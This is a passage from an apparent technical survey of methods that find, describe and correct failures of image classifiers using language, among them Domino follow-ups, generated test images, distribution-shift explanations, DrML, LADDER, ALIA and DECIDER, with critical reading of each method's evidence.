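Several participants wanted to see how the model performed on more images than the 20 they were shown. *VISLIX* (2025) describes a tool that helps with this. Experts who used it to examine a car detector could edit the description of a slice and search for other slices, such as cars in snowy weather. One of them found pictures in which the detector had correctly identified a car that the person labelling the data had missed. So a slice's high error rate can come from wrong labels rather than from conditions such as snow or distance.

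*HiBug2* (2025) reverses Domino's order. It first has a model list attributes that might matter for the task, then searches for combinations of them on which the classifier makes many errors. In the snow example, this would produce something like the table above if distance were on the list.

*GH-ESD* (2025) also starts from hypotheses about why a model fails. A VLM links each hypothesis to a region of the image, and a statistical test then checks it. The paper adds a benchmark of real object-detector failures annotated by experts, which are more realistic than planted slices. But a test that only compares error rates with and without snow would accept "snow" in the example, no matter how many images it used.

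Some newer research still aims for coherence. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding slices that have a high error rate and are as coherent as possible, because coherent slices are easier to interpret. That aim is sensible, but Johnson and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that an easily described slice has been correctly explained. Their results cover only Domino and PlaneSpot, so people may do better or worse with the newer tools.

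### Generating pictures to test a description

Researchers can generate images with a certain property instead of searching for photographs that have it. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) uses this method both to find failures and to test descriptions of them.

1. Generate many pictures of one class with a simple prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier fails.
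2. Group similar failures, and have a captioning model describe them in a few sentences.
3. Generate new pictures from that description, and measure the failure rate again.
4. Test each sentence of the description separately, to find out which one raises the failure rate.

Step 4 helps separate possible causes. One description of the misclassified flies mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. Testing its sentences one at a time suggested that the flower was the cause. In the same way, an engineer could generate images of a fox in snow, a distant fox on grass and a distant fox in snow, and compare the error rates.

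The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Wiles and colleagues ignored confusions between classes that share a parent category in WordNet.

| Class | Added property | All errors | One particular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly | On a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | Bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish | In a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | Chainlink fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

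Adding the flower made the classifier about 500 times as likely to label a fly "bee". This is much better evidence that flowers matter than a list of misclassified flies that happen to be on flowers. With another generator, DALL-E 2, the number of flies labelled "bee" also rose, from none to nine out of 30.

The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Among 30 pictures from Google Image Search, the number labelled "bee" rose from zero to two when the search included a flower. For crayfish in a net, the number labelled "chainlink fence" rose from zero to four. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the failures extend to real photographs, which is plausible, but with so few pictures either difference could be due to chance.

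### When the generator is at fault

A test with generated images is only fair if the generator changes the named property and nothing else. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fails this condition. An ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". An engineer might blame the grass for errors caused by the generator's other changes.

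Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, and Stable Diffusion's plates were almost all empty. When the researchers generated plates that looked more like ImageNet's, putting them in the grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%, while making them empty lowered it to 6%. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the classifier's answers confirmed that the missing food was the main problem. "In the grass" accurately described the failing pictures, but the grass explained only a small part of the drop.

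To make the better-matched plates, Vendrow and colleagues used textual inversion, which learns the embedding of one new "word" from the training images of a class without changing the image generator. When this word appears in a prompt, the generator draws objects like those in the training set. They learned a word for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and combined the words with phrases such as "in the snow" or "at night" to create 23 kinds of shift. They called the result ImageNet*, and some of the style changes in VisDiffBench come from it.

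They also used CLIP to remove pictures that didn't seem to show the right object or the right shift. In a user study, the object and the shift were each more likely to be present after this filtering. But the filter may also remove unusual pictures of the right object, which could be the ones a classifier gets wrong.

Other generator errors can make a classifier look worse than it is. If a generator draws a bee when the prompt asks for a fly on a flower, the test counts the classifier's correct answer, "bee", as an error. Wiles and colleagues found that their generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even for unambiguous prompts, which is higher than the failure rate they measured for any of the three classes with the simple prompt. Longer prompts can cause more mistakes. For example, a request for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon produced a picture with the lemon but no visible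 saltshaker. People can catch such cases by checking a random sample of the pictures.

Generated images can also be too easy. The ResNet-50 failed on 8% of the real flies in ImageNet's test set but on only 0.48% of the generated ones. Wiles and colleagues think the generator draws more typical examples. Failure rates on generated images are therefore not a good estimate of how often the classifier will fail in use, even if comparing the rates for two prompts is informative.

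The failures the method finds also depend on which images the generator tends to produce. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 in nature, so the method could report a problem with blue crayfish that hardly ever occurs. It can also miss more serious problems. For Persian cats, it found that a green background raised the failure rate to 0.64%, but missed that walking in snow raised it to 8.15%.

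### Describing a shift as a change to the data

Putting a fly on a flower changes one kind of picture into another. Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, apply this idea to whole datasets. They define an explanation of a shift as a rule T that turns the old data into something like the new data. With c for the cost of changing an example and φ for the distance between two distributions, they look for

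$$\min_{T\in\Omega}\ \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,T(x))\big]+\lambda\,\phi\big(P_{T(x)},P_{\text{new}}\big)$$

The first term favours small changes, and the second favours a close match with the new data. The set Ω contains only rules that people can understand. One kind of rule changes at most k features. Another divides the data into k clusters and moves all the examples in a cluster by the same amount.

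Pixels are not meaningful features, so for images Kulinski and Inouye suggest showing pairs of pictures before and after the change. The viewer then has to work out what changed. They considered an evaluation with people to be outside the scope of the paper.

They measure how good a rule is by the share of the shift that it explains. With P for the old data, Q for the new data and M(P) for the old data after the change, this is

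$$\text{PE}=1-\frac{W_2^2(M(P),Q)}{W_2^2(P,Q)}$$

where W<sub>2</sub>, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one set of data has to move to become the other. A perfect rule scores 100%, and one that leaves the data as far from the target as before scores zero.

A high score can hide a serious error about a small group. Suppose a new traffic camera makes day pictures 10 units brighter and night pictures 10 units darker. If 95% of the pictures are taken during the day, the rule "every picture is 10 units brighter" is right for 95% of pictures but wrong for every night picture.

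| Pictures | Old brightness | New brightness | Brightness according to the rule | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 150 | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| Night | 30 | 20 | 40 | −300% |
| All | | | | 80% |

The rule explains 80% of the shift overall, but an engineer who relied on it would expect night pictures to be easier to read, when they have become harder.

Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, found a less extreme case in census data. They looked for a rule that changes the records of low-income people so that, as a group, they resemble high-income people. The best overall rule explained 87% of the difference, but only 73.6% among women. It worked partly by changing people's recorded sex, which is no use to anyone trying to raise incomes.

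The proposed solution is to choose the rule with the highest share explained in its worst-explained group. In this example, the share explained among women rose to 81.8%, while the overall share fell only to 86.6%. The new rule changed education and age instead of sex.

For images, Stein and colleagues caption each picture, look for words to add or remove, and have Stable Diffusion draw a picture from the changed caption. In one comparison between sets of mammals, the ordinary method removed "horns" and added "spiky", which turned antelopes into porcupines. The group-aware method turned the antelopes into horses, which also have hooves.

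The scores for images were much lower than those for the census example. On ImageNet, the ordinary method explained an average of 4.5% of the shift overall and −16.6% for the worst group. The group-aware method raised these figures to 12.3% and −4.7%. The negative score means that the group-aware method's explanation still left at least one group of images further from the target than making no change.

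The method also needs someone to name the groups in advance. In the camera example, an engineer who had not thought of separating day from night would learn only that the rule explained 80% of the shift. Likewise, the description "fails in snow" may be true of a classifier on average even if it does better in snow on one species, such as a dark animal that stands out against white. To find such exceptions, an engineer has to compare the error rates with and without snow for each species.

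## Using descriptions to correct a classifier

Suppose the company accepts that its animal classifier fails in snow, adds 500 training pictures of animals in snow, and finds that accuracy on snow pictures has improved. The improvement may have come from using the description to choose the pictures, but any 500 extra pictures might have helped. The table continues the example from the previous section, with invented results after retraining.

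| Training pictures added | Accuracy with snow | Accuracy without snow | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 90.5% | 84.2% |
| 500 with snow | 75% | 89% | 86.2% |
| 500 chosen at random | 71% | 92% | 87.8% |

The snow pictures raised accuracy in snow by 16 points, but random pictures raised it by 12, so only four points depend on the description. The random pictures also gave better results overall. The company needed a control to find this out, which means running the same correction with a random or wrong description. A correction can also help by rebalancing the training data, for example by making a rare class more common, and a good control would reproduce that effect.

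Researchers have used descriptions to train a classifier on text, rebalance its training data, create new training data, and withhold images it will probably get wrong.

### Training on text in place of images

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) presents DrML, a system that needs no new images. It works with classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input. An engineer can give such a classifier the embedding of the phrase "a photo of a mallard in the bamboo forest" in place of an image embedding.

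Because of the modality gap, the classifier might respond to text quite differently. Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier will treat the two alike under these conditions:

- The difference between an image's embedding and its caption's embedding is the same vector g for every pair.
- All images have the same component along g, so g is at right angles to every difference between images.
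- Apart from that component, the image embeddings average to zero.

With W for the classifier's weights, x for an image and y for its caption, x = y + g, so

$$Wx = Wy + Wg$$

and the outputs are equal if Wg is zero. Training leads to this result because a component that is the same in every image cannot help to tell the classes apart. The proof uses a squared-error loss with class targets centred on zero and a penalty on large weights. In that loss, any response to g only adds to the error, so the best classifier has none.

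Real embeddings roughly meet the conditions. For CLIP on COCO, the gap for a single image-caption pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with the overall gap, which rose to 0.94 when Zhang and colleagues averaged the gap over each class. Many sentences about the same thing are therefore a more reliable substitute for a picture than one sentence, and DrML puts each description into 80 different templates.

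They also trained a linear classifier to recognise 80 kinds of object from image embeddings. Its macro F1, a measure of precision and recall averaged over the classes, was 0.679 on images and 0.543 on captions. Subtracting the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the captions raised the caption score to 0.617. Some of the remaining difference may exist because people do not mention every object in a picture when they caption it.

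### What DrML finds and corrects

DrML looks for errors by combining known attributes into sentences. For the Waterbirds dataset, 200 species and four places give 800 combinations. DrML uses the classifier's average probability for the right label on these sentences to predict its accuracy on matching pictures. For waterbirds on land, the predicted accuracy was 32.6% and the true accuracy was 32.3%.

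The predictions were much less accurate for a shape classifier trained only on orange triangles and green squares. DrML predicted 50.4% accuracy on pink triangles, and Zhang and colleagues count these as a correctly identified error slice because the training data had none. But the classifier was right on 98.6% of pink triangles, so an engineer who acted on the prediction would have had almost nothing to correct.

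DrML corrects the classifier by training it further on sentences about the groups with many errors. The table shows its results on Waterbirds alongside those of three alternatives. "Text only" is a classifier trained from scratch on sentences. JTT trains a classifier twice, the second time with extra weight on images that the first version got wrong. GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the highest error, which requires a group label for every training image. The last row is a calculation that assumes the classes are equally common and 95% of each appears in its usual surroundings, as in the training data.

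| Accuracy (%) | Before | DrML | Text only | JTT | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.3 | 55.6 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 73.7 |
| Landbirds on water | 65.2 | 82.7 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.5 | 97.0 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| Landbirds on land | 99.8 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Overall, in the usual mix | 95.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.7 |

For waterbirds on land, the weakest group, DrML does no better than JTT and is 18 points behind GroupDRO, although Zhang and colleagues write that it outperforms JTT and performs similarly to GroupDRO. DrML's advantage is that it barely lowers accuracy on the other groups. In the usual mix of pictures, it is the only one of the four methods that would raise overall accuracy. The others would lower it, because they improve accuracy on rare combinations but reduce it on common ones.

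A second task was recognising gender from faces, using a training set that was 92.8% White and 0.3% Black. DrML raised accuracy on Black faces from 90.0% to 90.8% and changed accuracy on the other three reported groups by at most 0.3 points.

The comparison does not include DrML with the wrong places in its sentences. The sentences also name 200 species, so they could teach the classifier something about birds regardless of the background. Training on "a mallard on the ocean" instead of "a mallard in the bamboo forest" would show how much of the gain depends on the place.

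### From hypotheses to rebalanced training

DrML requires a person to list the attributes. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) gets them from a language model instead, and it also works with classifiers that do not use CLIP.

1. Learn a linear map from the classifier's features to an image-text embedding space.
2. For one class, average the mapped features of the correctly classified images and subtract the average for the misclassified ones.
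3. Retrieve the captions, or sentences from radiology reports, that are closest to this difference. LADDER uses 200 for photographs and 100 for medical images.
4. Have GPT-4o suggest what the correctly classified images have that the others lack, and write five test sentences for each hypothesis.
5. Score every image against these sentences. If images with low scores have an error rate at least 10% above that of the whole class, treat them as an error slice.
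6. Use the scores to label each image as having or lacking the attribute. Select a balanced set of held-out images and retrain the classifier's last layer on it.
7. Repeat step 6 for each hypothesis. For a new image, use the version whose hypothesis matches the image best.

For pneumothorax, many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes. The classifier found about 98% of the pneumothorax cases that LADDER labelled as having a tube and 31% of those it labelled as having none. GPT-4o received only text.

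A simpler method, B2T ("bias-to-text"), works with keywords. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) describes how it obtains them from a captioning model and checks them with a scoring model. The score for a keyword k, as *ViG-Bias* (2024) gives it, is

$$s(k)=\text{sim}(k,D_{\text{wrong}})-\text{sim}(k,D_{\text{correct}})$$

where sim is the average similarity between the keyword and a set of images. If "bamboo" has an average similarity of 0.24 with misclassified waterbirds and 0.19 with correctly classified ones (invented figures), it scores 0.05. *ViG-Bias* also describes a variant that directs the captioner to the parts of the picture that influenced the classifier.

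Keywords are easy to check, but they cannot express every pattern. Ghosh and colleagues added a yellow and a red box to bird pictures. The yellow box was on the left in 95% of the training images of one class, while the positions were random in the other class. The word "box" fits every image, so it would not reveal the problem. GPT-4o correctly suggested the relative position of the boxes, but with the help of detailed captions that described their positions.

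Like Domino, both methods could name snow when distance is the real cause.

### How much of LADDER's gain comes from the descriptions

Ghosh and colleagues looked for slices in six datasets and report corrections for five: Waterbirds, CelebA, the NIH chest X-rays, and two sets of mammograms, RSNA and VinDr. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender. The misleading cue is chest tubes in the X-rays and calcifications in the mammograms. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the worst group, followed by overall accuracy for the photographs or overall AUROC (in %) for the medical images. In the medical datasets, the "worst group" is patients who have the disease or abnormality but not the misleading cue.

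| Dataset | Uncorrected | Balanced classes | True group labels | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 / 88.2 | 79.7 / 90.5 | 88.2 / 92.3 | 91.4 / 93.1 |
| CelebA | 62.2 / 94.1 | 87.3 / 92.5 | 87.1 / 89.3 | 88.9 / 89.8 |
| NIH | 60.3 / 87.4 | 68.5 / 82.7 | 70.5 / 86.1 | 76.2 / 86.8 |
| RSNA | 69.8 / 86.5 | 68.8 / 82.7 | 71.2 / 85.1 | 76.4 / 85.3 |
| VinDr | 45.6 / 86.9 | 63.3 / 82.9 | 68.1 / 83.8 | 82.5 / 86.2 |

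The third column shows CRT, which retrains the classifier on equal numbers of examples from each class and uses no descriptions or group labels. On CelebA, CRT comes within 1.6 points of LADDER on the worst group and is 2.7 points better overall, so nearly all of LADDER's gain there could come from rebalancing the classes. On the other datasets, LADDER does much better than CRT, which suggests that its hypotheses help.

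The fourth column is for DFR, which retrains the last layer much as LADDER does but balances the data with true group labels. LADDER's guessed labels can hardly be more accurate than the true ones, so something else must explain why it outperforms DFR, perhaps that it balances additional attributes or chooses a separate last layer for each image.

Ghosh and colleagues also applied LADDER's retraining to slices found by Domino and by another method, Facts. LADDER's own slices gave better worst-group accuracy. Because the retraining method was the same, this is good evidence that the choice of slice matters. But the comparison didn't include random attributes, so it doesn't show how much an arbitrary slice would have helped.

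The CelebA results also show a correction harming other groups. LADDER raised accuracy on the worst group by 26.7 points, but overall accuracy fell by 4.3 points, which can only happen if other groups did worse. If the worst group made up 1% of the photographs, then out of every 1,000 photographs the corrected classifier would get about three more right in that group and 46 fewer right in the others. That may be worthwhile if errors on the small group are especially harmful, but worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show the losses in other groups.

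A similar problem affects UrbanCars, where both the background and an object near the car can mislead the classifier. Ghosh and colleagues compare LADDER with Whac-A-Mole, an earlier method named for the way correcting one shortcut tends to make another worse. When both cues were misleading, LADDER's accuracy was 3.8 points below its average and Whac-A-Mole's was 5.8 points below its own, and they conclude that LADDER is more accurate. But LADDER's average was lower, at 92.2% compared with 95.2%. Subtracting the gaps from these averages gives 88.4% for LADDER and 89.4% for Whac-A-Mole, so LADDER seems to make more errors, although they are more evenly spread.

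### Creating training data from a description

Rebalancing needs at least a few examples from the weak group, so the company can't use it if it has only photographs but expects to use its classifier on paintings. Dunlap, who led the work on VisDiff, also led work on two systems for this situation.

Training on photographs can make a model worse on other kinds of images. *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (2025) compares CLIP without further training to a linear classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings of photographs. The linear classifier was better on new photographs in all four tests. It was also better on paintings (61.4% against 52.8%), but worse on clipart (86.8% against 90.3%), sculptures (74.4% against 82.1%) and 3D images (63.8% against 66.3%).

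*Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains* (2022) introduced LADS, which changes the training embeddings to try to prevent this loss. The user describes the old and the new domain, for example with "a photo of a" and "a painting of a" followed by the class name. A small network then learns to move each photograph's embedding in the direction from the first text to the second. One part of the network's training objective rewards movement in that direction, and another penalises changes that make the class harder to recognise. The classifier trains on both the original and the moved embeddings.

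In the simplified embeddings used earlier, with numbers for an everyday scene, clipart style, a cat and a dog, LADS would turn a photograph of a cat into clipart of a cat like this:

$$(1,0,1,0)\rightarrow(1,1,1,0)$$

LADS does not use an image generator, so it avoids the computation and errors involved in generating images. According to *LARE* (2024), a paper that proposes an alternative, LADS can improve accuracy in the named domain while preserving it in the original one. But each description covers only one new domain, and the method does not account for variety within it, such as different backgrounds or numbers of objects.

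*Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* has a language model list many possible domains, so there is no need to predict the right one. A control for LADS would be to move the embeddings towards a domain that isn't in the test. If "a sculpture of a" improved accuracy on paintings as much as "a painting of a" did, the benefit would come from more varied training data.

ALIA uses descriptions to create more training images. According to *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024), it captions example images and has GPT-4 summarise the captions as descriptions of domains without mentioning the classes. It then edits existing pictures to match these descriptions, so "in a forest" should change a bird's surroundings without changing the bird.

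*A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports that ALIA's class-balanced accuracy on Waterbirds was 7% better than that of other augmentation methods, while its accuracy on pictures like those in the training set was about the same. In overall accuracy, ALIA beat every alternative except real pictures from the new domain, so collecting such pictures is worthwhile for a company that can do it.

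The comparison with other augmentation makes it less likely that ALIA's gain comes only from having more images. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions, because ALIA can replace the whole background, while ordinary augmentation crops or recolours a picture. Editing the same pictures with randomly chosen places would be a closer control. Random backgrounds might work very well on Waterbirds, because they would also break the correlation between the bird and its surroundings.

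ALIA also doesn't use the classifier's errors, so it may produce more forest images even if the classifier already handles forests well. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* criticises ALIA for this and for not revising its prompts based on the generated images. The paper proposes a method that uses both kinds of feedback and reports that it outperformed ALIA with less data.

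### Withholding images the classifier will probably get wrong

*DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) aims to predict a classifier's errors without changing the classifier. An operator can then send the doubtful images to a person. The method uses descriptions of the classes rather than of a shift.

1. Ask GPT-3 for visual attributes of each class, such as "whiskers" and "pointy ears" for a cat.
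2. Train a second classifier that starts from the first one's early features and turns them into an embedding in CLIP's space. It scores each class by how well this embedding matches the class's attributes.
3. Run both classifiers on a new image and measure how far they disagree.

With p<sub>c</sub> for the original classifier's probability for class c and q<sub>c</sub> for the second one's, the disagreement is the cross-entropy

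$$s=-\sum_c p_c\log q_c$$

Suppose the original classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. If the second classifier gives them 0.95 and 0.05, s is 0.35. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.8, s is 1.47. A threshold between these two values of s would flag the image only in the second case.

Subramanyam and colleagues compared DECIDER with three standard confidence scores: the largest softmax probability; entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities; and energy, which combines the raw class scores. The table gives the Matthews correlation between the flags and the actual errors, which is 1 for perfect flags and about 0 for random ones. DECIDER can score a class by the average match with its attributes or by the best match.

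| Test images | Best standard score | DECIDER, average match | DECIDER, best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.283 | 0.358 | 0.460 |
| CelebA | 0.368 | 0.493 | 0.374 |
| Cats and dogs, few cats in training | 0.343 | 0.544 | 0.553 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.514 | 0.527 | 0.529 |
| CIFAR100 with noise, blur and similar damage | 0.377 | 0.401 | 0.402 |

DECIDER is ahead in every row, but its advantage is small when the images are ordinary or damaged. On CelebA, the advantage depends on the choice of match, which an engineer would have to make using other images. The advantage is largest where the training data were misleading or unbalanced. This makes sense because a classifier that has learned to rely on water can be very confident about a landbird on a lake, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

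On Waterbirds, DECIDER flagged 60.6% of the errors and accepted 85.8% of the correct answers, compared with 48.8% and 80.2% for entropy. These rates give the following results for 1,000 images with 200 errors.

| | Errors withheld | Correct answers withheld | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Entropy | 98 | 158 | 86% |
| DECIDER | 121 | 114 | 90% |

The classifier itself has not improved. Accuracy on the accepted images rises because a person now has to deal with 235 of the 1,000.

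Subramanyam and colleagues also tested DECIDER with worse descriptions on Waterbirds. The correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 when they added five attributes from the other class to each class's list, and to 0.33 when they removed five of the right attributes. They take this as a sign of robustness, because both results are still above the 0.28 for entropy. The drop is also the most direct evidence from any of these systems that the words matter, since DECIDER lost about two thirds of its lead over entropy when the lists were imperfect.

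The lists still contained correct attributes, so this is not quite a wrong-description control. With completely wrong lists, DECIDER might lose its whole lead, or it might keep some because of how its second classifier is trained. That training includes altered images and gives extra weight to difficult cases, which could help without any attributes. Disagreement among five ordinary classifiers predicted errors less well than DECIDER did, so comparing several classifiers isn't enough by itself to produce that lead.

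DECIDER can also suggest an explanation by lowering the weights of individual attributes until the second classifier's output matches the original's. For a cat that the classifier called a dog, this reduced the weight of "thin whiskers", and Subramanyam and colleagues infer that the classifier paid too little attention to the whiskers. They may be right, but the procedure changes only the second classifier. A better test would be to hide the whiskers in pictures that the original classifier gets right.

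Withholding can also affect groups unequally. If a classifier makes most of its errors on one group of people, a good detector will withhold that group's images most often, so those people will wait longer for an answer. A poor detector may accept the group's errors while catching those of everyone else. The CelebA recall figures cover all the photographs together, so they do not show which would happen to blond men.
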